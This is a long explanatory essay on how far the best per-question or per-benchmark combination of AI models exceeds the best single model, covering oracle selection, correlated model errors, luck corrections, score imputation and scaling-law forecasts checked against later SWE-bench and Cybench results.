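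The best decathlon score has risen slowly. Daley Thompson's winning total at the 1984 Olympics comes to 8,847 points on the current tables, and the best score improved by only 279 points over the next 34 years. At that pace, it would take more than four centuries for a decathlete to match today's envelope on average.

It is even harder for one athlete to match the best mark in every event. In 2018 Mayer beat the winning marks from the 1896 Olympics in eight of the nine decathlon events held there. The exception was the 1,500 metres, which Edwin Flack had won in 4:33.2, about three seconds faster than Mayer. Decathletes run it last, after nine other events over two days, and the muscle that helps them in the throws slows them down in a distance race. The 1,500 metres is like the low-loading task in the one-factor calculation.

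### Where models differ from athletes

An AI developer can combine strengths in ways that an athlete can't. Mayer couldn't take over a record holder's pole vault and keep his own hurdling, but a developer can copy a model exactly and train the copy further, or merge several models into one. A company can also keep its models separate and send each question to the one likely to answer it best. It is free to sell this software equivalent of a team of ten record holders, which could score 12,676 points in the decathlon if the rules allowed teams.

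Models also differ from people in how they are prepared for tests. Krakauer points out that each model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, and that developers train on overlapping collections of text and work towards benchmarks they already know. People mostly take intelligence tests without preparing. Shalizi notes that the positive correlations are clearest when researchers leave out people with special training for one of the tests, and a similar exclusion might leave no AI developers. The strongest reply to Shalizi is that independently designed test batteries agree, and this agreement is therefore harder to reproduce for AI.

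The effect of such training on the envelope depends on how much it also improves performance on other tasks. In people, it seems to do so very little. Dalliard cites an analysis in which practice raised scores most on the tests with the lowest loadings on the general factor. If models were the same, training for a benchmark would raise the envelope but barely change the model's other scores. But a developer can train one model for many benchmarks at once, whereas a decathlete who spends more hours on the discus has fewer left for running.

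The biggest difference between decathletes and AI models is the pace of improvement. The human envelope is about 3,550 points ahead of the decathlon record, which rises by 8 points a year. In Anthropic's November table, the spread of specific strengths among the three closely matched AI models was less than a third of what the leader had gained in a single release. Decathlon scores are therefore a poor guide to how long one AI model needs to match an envelope on average. They are a better guide to the last few records, if any of those depend on something that conflicts with the rest of a model's training, as distance running conflicts with throwing.

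## How far above the best single model does the envelope stand?

AI models come much closer to their envelope than decathletes do to theirs. Choosing the best model for each benchmark typically gives an average half a point to five points higher than the best single model's. Choosing the best model for each question gives an average about one to 24 points higher in the studies below. Part of this larger gap is luck, because a correct guess counts as a solved question.

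### Oracle selection

The item-level envelope is the score that oracle selection would reach by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. No user can do this in advance, but anyone with the models' recorded answers can estimate the score afterwards.

Benchmark scores alone aren't enough for this calculation. In the next table, model A answers the first two questions of a four-question test correctly, and three other models also score 50%.

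| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score | Envelope with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% | |
| Model B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | wrong | right | right | wrong | 50% | 75% |
| Model D | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% | 100% |

A leaderboard would show 50% for all four models. B fails on the same questions as A, so adding B to A does not raise their combined score. D fails only on questions that A gets right, so A and D together answer every question correctly.

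With three or more models, even knowing how often each pair fails together isn't enough to determine how far the envelope stands above the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves this in general, but four questions and three models (E, F and G) can illustrate it.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that fail, case 1 | none | F, G | E, G | E, F | 100% |
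| Models that fail, case 2 | E, F, G | E | F | G | 75% |

In both cases, each model answers half of the questions correctly and each pair fails together on exactly one question, but only case 2 has a question that every model fails. The average correlation between models' errors therefore can't determine the envelope. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs.

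### The gap in recorded scores

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models on 21 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its main averages. The best single model scores 68.0%. Choosing the best model for each dataset raises this to 73.1%, and choosing the best for each question, the item-level envelope, raises it to 91.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from switching models between questions in the same dataset, which a benchmark matrix can't show.

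Fowler and colleagues ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks in coding, reasoning, medicine and other fields. The top model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and an oracle that chose the best model for each question averaged 88.8% after a correction for luck. The 82.4% is already an envelope, because different models can have the top score on different benchmarks. In another table, no single model averages more than 69%. If that table weights the benchmarks in the same way, choosing the best model for each benchmark adds about 13 points over the best single model, and choosing for each question adds about 6 more.

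According to the subtitle of their paper, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is a reduction in errors, and achieving it requires much more than oracle selection. All 21 models answer each question ten times, and a perfect, free judge picks a correct answer if any of the 210 is correct. Accuracy then averages 95.2%, at about 55 times the cost of the top model.

Oracle selection alone reduces errors by 54% in their calculation. This figure averages the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so nearly solved tests have a large influence. A rise from 95.1% to 99.3% on a set of C++ exercises counts as an 86% reduction, but a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 counts as only 14%. The average error falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company with a commercial interest in routing questions between models,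 which is a reason to look at the scores themselves rather than the 54% figure.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps with fewer models. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI judge marked each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88.4%, and the best of the three answers to each question averaged 92.8%. Choosing the best model for each discipline, such as finance or strategy, would raise the average only to about 88.9%. Some of the gain from choosing the best answer to each question is probably grading noise, since the highest of three marks will often be generous.

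In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) gave 500 math problems to three freely downloadable models, two of them strong at reasoning, and collected 30 answers per problem from each model.

| Data | Models | Best single model | Best model per test or subject | Best model per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMRouterBench* | 33 | 68.0% | 73.1% | 91.6% |
| Fowler and colleagues | 21 | about 69% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
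| Patel and colleagues | 3 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | – | 94.8% |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, programming | 18 | 82.5% | – | 92.1% |
| Chen, MATH-500 | 3 | 96.1% | – | 97.4% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Adding models raises the envelope, as in the one-factor calculation, and when the best model already scores 96%, the envelope can be at most 4 percentage points higher. Only Fowler et al. and Chen used repeated answers to reduce the effect of luck.

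Routers are programs designed to pick the best model for each question. On LLMRouterBench the best router averaged 71.9%, about a sixth of the way from the best single model to the item-level envelope. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored higher. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that many of 21 routing methods levelled off at a similar accuracy, far below the oracle, and that more training data and larger networks helped only modestly. In another test, GPT-5 mini acted as the router for 15 models. It received a summary of each model's strengths but still sent every question to the best single model.

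If models led on different questions because of broad specialities, such as geometry or contract law, a router could learn those specialities from the wording of the questions. Given the routers' failures, much of the item-level gap probably consists of scattered successes. Some may reflect real abilities that the wording doesn't reveal, which is how *The Routing Plateau* explains the failures, and some are luck. A forecaster shouldn't treat each success as a separate skill that a future model has to acquire.

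### Shared mistakes

The envelope would be much higher if models failed independently. Even if each of the 67 models on MATH-500 independently had a 50% chance of failing each problem, all 67 would almost never fail the same one. In practice, some problems are hard for every model, and a few may have wrong answer keys.

Faulty questions can lower an envelope. For *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) asked experts who didn't know how the models had done to review 40 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, but only 5 of 20 that every model had answered correctly. If the marked answer is wrong, a better model may never match it, so a forecast that scores will eventually reach 100% would be wrong.

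There is good evidence that capable models make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar errors, even after adjusting for the similarity that their accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. This is only indirect evidence about the envelope, because the envelope depends on which questions each model gets wrong, not on whether their wrong answers match. But shared wrong answers suggest shared causes, such as similar training data.

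Outside standard benchmarks, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the result. In earlier, separate research, correlations between human forecasters were typically 0.1 to 0.3.

If models' errors continue to become more similar, each additional leading model will solve fewer questions that the others miss, and the item-level envelope will move closer to the best single model. The limited gains from voting already suggest that errors overlap strongly. Ye and colleagues tested 21 models on the 359 questions that remained after the review. The best model scored 90.0%, a majority vote among the top three also scored 90.0%, and votes among the top five or seven scored 91.1%. The five strongest reasoning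 models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

They then tried every team of three, five or seven models. The best of the 20,349 five-model teams scored 92.5%, or nine more correct answers than the best single model. But they chose this team on the same questions they used to score it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. One member of the team had only 0.8 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues suggest that a weak model can contribute useful votes if its errors differ from those of the other models, but luck is at least as plausible an explanation for its place on the team after such a large search.

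The gap should be larger between models with different origins. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, applied oracle selection to 71 open models that had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. For each text, their oracle takes the model with the lowest loss. They then fitted curves of loss against the total number of parameters:

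$$\text{loss}_{\text{single}}=\frac{1.11}{P^{0.358}}+2.21,\qquad \text{loss}_{\text{oracle}}=\frac{2.02}{P^{0.350}}+1.25,$$

where $P$ is in billions. The last number in each formula is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters, and it is 43% lower for the oracle.

The floors are extrapolations far beyond the tested models, the single-model curve has only twelve points, and a fall in loss can't be converted directly into benchmark points. The comparison between pairs of models is more useful for understanding the envelope, because pairs from different model families reached a lower floor than pairs from the same family. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also found that errors were slightly less correlated between providers than within them (0.46 against 0.53 on a mix of easier tests, and 0.38 against 0.40 on MMLU-Pro). Using models from different developers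 therefore adds some diversity, but leading models from different companies still share many failures.

### The winner's curse

Suppose $L$ models have exactly the same chance of answering a question correctly, and each answers it $G$ times. The envelope should equal this common chance, because no model is better than the others. But the usual calculation takes the highest of $L$ noisy averages. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single mark, so the average of $G$ marks has a standard deviation of $s=\sigma/\sqrt{G}$. If the error $X_l$ in each model's average is normally distributed, then for any positive number $t$

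$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_l]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t\max X_l}\right]\;\le\;\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{tX_l}\right]=L\,e^{t^2s^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max X_l]\;\le\;\frac{\ln L}{t}+\frac{t\,s^2}{2}.$$

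The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln L}/s$, where it equals

$$s\sqrt{2\ln L}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}.$$

Fowler and colleagues use this expression to approximate the upward error. For 21 models it is about 30% too high, since $\sqrt{2\ln 21}=2.47$ and the exact average for the highest of 21 standard normal values is 1.89. It still shows that four times as many runs halve the error, while adding models increases it slowly.

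The error can be very large on a single question. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering correctly and each answers ten times, the highest average will be about 79%. The error is worst with one recorded answer per model. If 33 models each have a 3% chance on a hard question, at least one will get it right about 63% of the time, but any one model will succeed only 3% of the time. Routers on LLMRouterBench often miss the only model that answered correctly, but in cases like this no model is a better choice than the others.

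Multiple-choice tests make lucky answers common. In the BioEVAL data, at least one of the 21 models answered 358 of the 359 four-option questions correctly, an item-level envelope of 99.7%. But if 21 programs guessed at random, there would be expected to be only about one question that none of them got right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compares two formats of the same 79 questions from GPQA Diamond. With answer options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models missed the same ten questions, so the envelope fell to 87%. The best model's accuracy also fell, from 91% to 77%, so the envelope's lead over the best model was roughly ten points in both formats.

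### Correcting for luck

Fowler and colleagues correct the oracle's score in two ways. One is extrapolation. They calculate the score with different numbers of runs, up to ten, and fit a curve of the form

$$\alpha+\beta\,G^{-\lambda},$$

where $\alpha$ is the level that the curve would approach with unlimited runs. In their simulations, this form fits well only from about 50 runs. With ten runs they use a more flexible curve, which makes the extrapolation less certain.

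The other method is a statistical model. It assigns each question a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model an aptitude for each topic. A neural network converts these into a chance of success. If an AI model did unusually well on one question but poorly on similar ones, the method treats part of that success as luck. This is reasonable on average, but it could discount a real strength that shows up on only a few questions.

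The correction lowers the oracle's average only from 89.4% to 88.8%. Models are consistent on many questions, and luck can't raise the oracle's score when a model always succeeds or always fails. The largest correction is on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where the oracle falls from 53.6% to 49.1%. The top model scored 35.8%, so luck accounted for about a quarter of the apparent gap between it and the oracle. The paper's figure of up to 8.7% inflation must be relative, because no difference in the table exceeds 4.5 percentage points.

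Chen's 30 answers per problem show the effect without an elaborate correction. Sending each problem to the model with the highest success rate on it would give 97.4%, which is 1.27 points above the best single model. An oracle that uses one recorded answer from each of the three models averages 98.0%, ranging from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which of the 30 runs it uses. About a third of the oracle's apparent lead over the best single model therefore comes from having three attempts instead of one. Three attempts by the smallest model alone also reach 98.0% if someone picks out the correct answer.

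Repeated attempts by one model can therefore produce some of the gains that seem to require several models, as GPT-5's 32 runs did on FrontierMath. Anyone who can easily check answers can benefit from this without an oracle, and that also matters when several models work on one harmful task.

A simpler safeguard is to choose the best model for each question on half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that luck in the first half can't raise the score. The result will tend to be slightly too low, because a choice based on fewer runs will sometimes be wrong. The true envelope should therefore lie between this figure and the uncorrected one.

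For whole benchmarks, researchers can test whether a record holder is reliably better than its rivals. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Aggregation* for 27 models that make predictions from tables of data, using repeated tests on 51 datasets. They counted a model as irreplaceable on a dataset only if its average score there was significantly better than every other model's. Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two models are equal, but the method avoids treating every narrow lead as a specific ability. It would also be useful for language models if testers published repeated runs.

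### Set-ups, selective reporting and leaked questions

Luck also raises the best score on a whole benchmark, though by much less than on a single question. Suppose five models each have an 80% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. A model's score on one run has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the highest of the five scores will average about 83.3%. Averaging each model's score over four runs would halve the 3.3-point excess.

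Developers can raise an AI agent's score by trying many set-ups, because the score depends on both the model and the software around it, including its instructions, tools and time limit. If a developer tries ten equally good set-ups on the same test and reports the best result, that score will be about 4.4 points too high on average, by chance. If one set-up is better than the others, the improvement is real, but it comes from the combination of model and software. Part of a record holder's lead over models with standard set-ups may therefore come from careful tuning of its set-up.

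Prompts can have a similar effect. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), choosing the best combination of model and prompt for each of four tests gives an average score of 79.6%, compared with 77.6% for the best single combination used on all four. The top score in school mathematics came from a model that was shown worked examples, and the top score on science questions came from a different model that was shown none. The two-point gap reflects differences between prompts as well as between models, so a developer could close part of it without training a new model.

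Selective reporting makes the winner's curse harder to correct. The $L$ in the formula should include every attempt that could have become the record, but outsiders don't know how many attempts went unpublished. A company's choice of tests for a launch table can instead make the envelope gap look too small.

Scoring errors don't average out over repeated runs. An early grading program for *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* misread wordy answers, and fixing it changed Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 points, compared with an average of 5 points across the models. If such errors help some models and hurt others, the highest score is more likely to come from a model they helped.

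If one model in twenty has memorised leaked test answers, it barely changes the average score but can raise the envelope. Patel and colleagues looked for leaks by searching five large public collections of training text for short passages from their business cases and solutions. They found none, but AI companies keep their training data secret, so the search can't rule out leaks.

Their finance questions may show a milder form of the problem. The three models averaged 85.9% on questions about real companies but 70.9% on questions about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had learned about the real companies from financial reports and news. Unlike a memorised answer, such knowledge is useful, but scores that depend on it are a poor guide to how well a model would analyse a company it has never read about.

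## Can a new model's scores be predicted from those of earlier models?

A new model's scores on a few benchmarks usually predict its other scores to within about six points. Forecasting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet is harder, because the forecaster also has to guess how capable it will be overall. Both kinds of prediction rely on the general factor and work best for models that resemble earlier ones, so they may be less accurate for a model that is about to raise the envelope.

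### Filling in missing scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, by Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, describes BenchPress, a method for predicting the missing scores in a matrix of models and benchmarks from the known ones. Their May 2026 matrix has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its cells (23%). They left out models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. They also kept only one setting of each model and one version of each benchmark, because BenchPress could otherwise copy a score from a near-duplicate.

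BenchPress first converts each percentage score $s$ to log-odds, $\log(s/(100-s))$. This conversion, the logit transform, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%: a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75. It then rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat{x}_{mb}=\bar{x}+(\bar{x}_{m}-\bar{x})+(\bar{x}_{b}-\bar{x})+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

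The first three terms are the overall average, the model's distance from it and the benchmark's distance from it. With these alone, a model that is strong on its known tests would be predicted to beat the average by the same amount on every other test. The last two terms adjust for the kind of test. Each model has two numbers, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$, and each benchmark has two matching ones, which is why this is called a rank-2 method. These numbers let BenchPress predict, for example, that a model will do better at coding than at competition mathematics.

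BenchPress finds these numbers by solving for the models' values while holding the benchmarks' values fixed, then doing the reverse, and repeating. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting a handful of scores too closely. It then converts the predictions back to percentages.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the method by hiding half of each model's scores at random and predicting them. The median error was 4.6 points. In a related test, two factors gave the lowest error, and adding more made the predictions worse.

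This is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but not to predict which of the leading models will hold a record. When two models' scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 84% for all pairs. These figures are medians across benchmarks, so they can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that BenchPress was right only about 56% of the time when scores were less than five points apart, as leading models' scores often are.

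More complete data doesn't remove the error. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* applied similar methods to a complete table of 16 AI systems and 54 scores. With half the scores hidden, the typical error was 6.3 points, and on one benchmark it was 22.

More elaborate methods don't consistently help either. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on artificial matrices and used it to fill in missing entries in real ones. With 15 known scores, the network predicted better than a simpler regression method on the BenchPress data and one other collection, but worse on two more. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from noise, or from specific abilities that can't be inferred from a model's other scores.

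BenchPress depends heavily on data from closely matching benchmarks and models. Its predictions got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, but not measurably worse when they removed all benchmarks in the same category. Removing models with very similar scores also made predictions worse, while removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect. When they predicted scores for the newest third of the models from three known scores each, data from the middle third gave more accurate predictions than data from the oldest third.

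### A test on later models

Predicting randomly hidden cells is easier than real forecasting, because the table still includes models released after the one being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore also tested BenchPress on 27 models released after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1. For each model, BenchPress could use only the scores of models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores.

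| Known scores | Reported median error (points) | Rough estimate for the hidden scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The reported errors understate the real prediction errors because each known score counts as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are zero by definition, and only a quarter of the real predictions have errors below the median of all 30. The last column corrects for this, assuming that each model has 30 scores and that the errors follow a bell curve. The exact figures depend on those assumptions, but most of the apparent gain from knowing ten scores instead of five comes from counting known scores as predictions. Knowing five scores instead of one still reduces the error by about a third.

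The same counting affects the paper's claim that five well-chosen benchmarks are enough to recover a model's other scores to within 3.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used the same data to choose the five benchmarks and to measure the error, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate for new data.

The dated test left out the newest releases, on the grounds that nearly the whole table would be available for predicting them and the test would hardly be historical. However, those releases include the models most likely to have outperformed everything before them. The test also dropped any score for which BenchPress could give no prediction. These presumably include scores on benchmarks that no earlier model had taken, since the method can't predict those.

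### New models that beat all earlier ones

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. The methods could also use the full results of other models. Across 19 benchmarks, the researchers first chose the new models at random. They then repeated the test with the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and the best 30% as the new ones, so that every new model was better than all the earlier ones.

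| Method | Average error, new models chosen at random (points) | Average error, new models all better (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Statistical model of question difficulty (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, the plain average was more accurate than every other method except AIPW. The regressions, which had been the most accurate methods, became nearly three times as inaccurate as the plain average. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. With 200 questions, the simple regression was off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

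As a simplified example, suppose earlier models average 50% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score on 50 random questions has a sampling error of about 7 points. If a new model gets 60% on those questions, part of its lead is probably luck, so a regression counts only two-thirds of the lead and predicts 57% for the full benchmark. For models like the earlier ones, this adjustment reduces the average error from about 5.6 points to 4.6. But if a new model would score 80% on the full benchmark, the regression will predict 70% on average, because the same adjustment removes a third of the real improvement.

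AIPW avoids most of this problem because it starts from the plain average. It uses other models' results only to estimate whether the 50 questions were easier or harder than the rest, and adjusts the average to compensate. If its predictions are too low by the same amount on every question, the error cancels out. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage was a modest 13% when the new models were better than the earlier ones.

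These results are compatible with BenchPress's success, partly because the methods are compared with different baselines. BenchPress predicts a new model's score on a benchmark that hasn't been run on that model. Without the prediction there would be no estimate, so an error of six points is useful. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods they tested with running the model on a random sample of the benchmark's questions. In their data, 50 such questions gave an average error of less than five points, so a small direct test may well be more accurate than BenchPress.

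The two tests also differ in their new models. Many of the 27 in the dated test probably scored about as well as some earlier models, since a newer model isn't always better. In the harder test by Zhang and colleagues, every new model beat every earlier one, and the 20% of models in between were left out. Most real releases are easier to predict than that, because a new leader usually follows another strong model. In both papers, predictions are better when the new model resembles earlier ones.

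Zeng and Papailiopoulos found high-scoring models easier to predict than weak ones, which may seem to contradict this, but they used the random-cell test, where the table included the strong models' peers, some of which came later. Neither paper tests whether a record-breaking model's other scores can be predicted from a few of its scores, which is the case that matters most for the envelope.

### Observational scaling laws

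Forecasting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet requires an estimate of its general capability. A scaling law provides one, using a formula that links a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Researchers usually fit such a law by training a series of models of different sizes in the same way, which is expensive.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted their laws to public models instead. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models built in the same way at different sizes. The first component captured about 80% of the variation in eight sets of test scores, and the first three captured 97%. Their method uses these components as measures of capability in two formulas:

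$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \text{score}_m\approx\sigma(\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha).$$

Here $S_m$ is the model's position on the three components, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The numbers $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability. The second formula is the same for all families, so data from many developers can help predict scores on a new test.

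Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 smaller models and used them to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. Compute alone predicted those scores much less accurately than the components did, probably because model families differ so much in how efficiently they use it. In May 2024 they registered predictions, which they checked that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open model. The predictions matched the results well on the tasks they show. On two sets of agent tasks, they held back the top tenth of models and accurately predicted their results from ordinary tests, but the held-back models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one set and GPT-4 on the other.

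One likely reason these forecasts for stronger models worked, when those tested by Zhang and colleagues failed, is that an S-shaped curve in three components has few parameters to fit and keeps rising with capability. The regressions instead predicted scores for strong models that were too close to the earlier average. Ruan and colleagues also had the stronger models' full scores on ordinary benchmarks, so their test was closer to filling in missing scores than to forecasting an unknown model. Without those scores, a forecaster needs to know the future model's family and compute, which developers of leading models seldom publish.

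### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) replaced compute with the release date, which is always public. They fitted a straight line from release date to general capability, using only frontier points, meaning models that scored higher than every earlier one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from general capability to the score on each benchmark. For this curve they used all the models, because they expected leading models to follow the same curve as the others.

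The study tried two measures of general capability, the first component and the model's rating from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. It compared methods with a backtest, in which forecasts made from old data are checked against what happened next, using 38 models and six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

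| Intermediate step | Starting from release date (points) | Starting from compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the first component as an intermediate step reduced the error of date-based forecasts by about a third, from 12.5 points to 8.2. This is the most direct evidence that a general factor helps to forecast the scores of leading models. But the test had few frontier data points, and some forecasts covered only two months. The rating made compute-based forecasts much worse, which also suggests that the differences between methods are uncertain.

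In the straight-line fit of capability against date, the date accounted for more than 91% of the variation among frontier points. Zhu found that it accounted for about half of the variation among leaderboard entries in general. Much of this difference comes from the choice of points. Each frontier point must be higher than the last, so frontier points nearly always correlate strongly with time. The good fit therefore doesn't mean that a typical new release will land near the line.

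### The forecasts for January 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 with their method. They based the forecasts on Chatbot Arena ratings rather than the first component, because many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate it. They made a lower and a higher forecast for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. The lower forecast was for models running in the same simple software, with a command line, Python and a file editor. The higher forecast was for the best publicly reported results, which often came from software tuned for the test. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62% with the best software.

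| Test | Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 77.8% | 24 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | Simple | 55% | 89% | 34 points too low |
| Cybench | Best public | 66% | 89% | 23 points too low |

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. This was a record at the time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The forecast of 87% and the survey median of 88% for the end of 2025 were therefore slightly too high. The record passed 87% in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

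The forecast for models run with simple software was much further off. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program for running coding models, in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that even the much smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a leaderboard where models could use only a command line. These programs differ from the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but the difference is unlikely to explain the 24-point gap between Opus 4.5's score and the forecast.

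Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 89% on Cybench, averaged over 30 attempts at each of 35 tasks. This score isn't strictly comparable with the forecasts, because Anthropic left out some of the tasks and ran the model in its own software. Still, both forecasts were clearly too low.

The forecast dates were off in similar ways. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best SWE-bench result to reach 90% around March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). With simple software, they expected 90% in January 2028, but by September 2026 Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent. On Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best result to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, before that interval began,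 solved all 35 tasks in every attempt.

One cause of these errors was a change in how developers improved models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning models became common, and they warned that the change could make their forecasts too low. They also forecast a 33-point gap between SWE-bench scores with simple and tuned software, but the two results for Opus 4.5 are only 3 points apart. Newer models can probably do much of what the tuned software used to do.

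Faster general progress can't be the whole explanation, however. If Opus 4.5 had only been more capable overall than the forecast assumed, it should have beaten the forecasts for the best results on both tests, but it scored 6 points below the forecast on SWE-bench and 23 points above it on Cybench. The forecasts must therefore also have been wrong about how general capability translates into scores on each test. Pimpale and colleagues suspected that developers had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench. If so, Cybench had more room for quick gains, which a curve fitted to past results couldn't show.

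### What general capability adds to a forecast

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a model's general capability, then derive its score on every benchmark from that one forecast. This gives the scores to expect from a single model, which Krakauer's separate curves for each benchmark can't do. Because they fit the relationship between capability and scores to all models, it predicts the typical score of a model with that capability. The model with the best score on a benchmark usually also has an exceptional ability specific to that benchmark, so the envelope will tend to be somewhat higher than the forecast.

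A general factor also helps when a test is new. Three or four record scores are too few to fit a trend, but scores from a dozen models of different strengths may be enough to link the test to general capability. A forecaster can then use the longer history of general capability to estimate when scores on the test will rise. However, this link can shift within a year, as it did on Cybench.

Even if we knew a future model's general capability exactly, predictions of its test scores would still have sizeable errors. In another backtest, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores from each model's actual first component instead of forecasting it, and the error was still 6.8 points. If errors of that size were independent across ten tests and followed a bell curve, a forecast would have an even chance of missing at least one score by more than 12 points. A forecast can therefore be good on average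 but badly wrong about the new model's best or worst test, which matters a great deal if that test measures something dangerous.

Forecasts can also be wrong about the pace of general progress. Ho and colleagues extrapolate the frontier on their capability scale at 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They call this forecast naive because a change in what drives progress could break the trend. Forecasters can't foresee such a change from a general factor. If the trend breaks, the forecasts for all tests will probably be wrong in the same direction.

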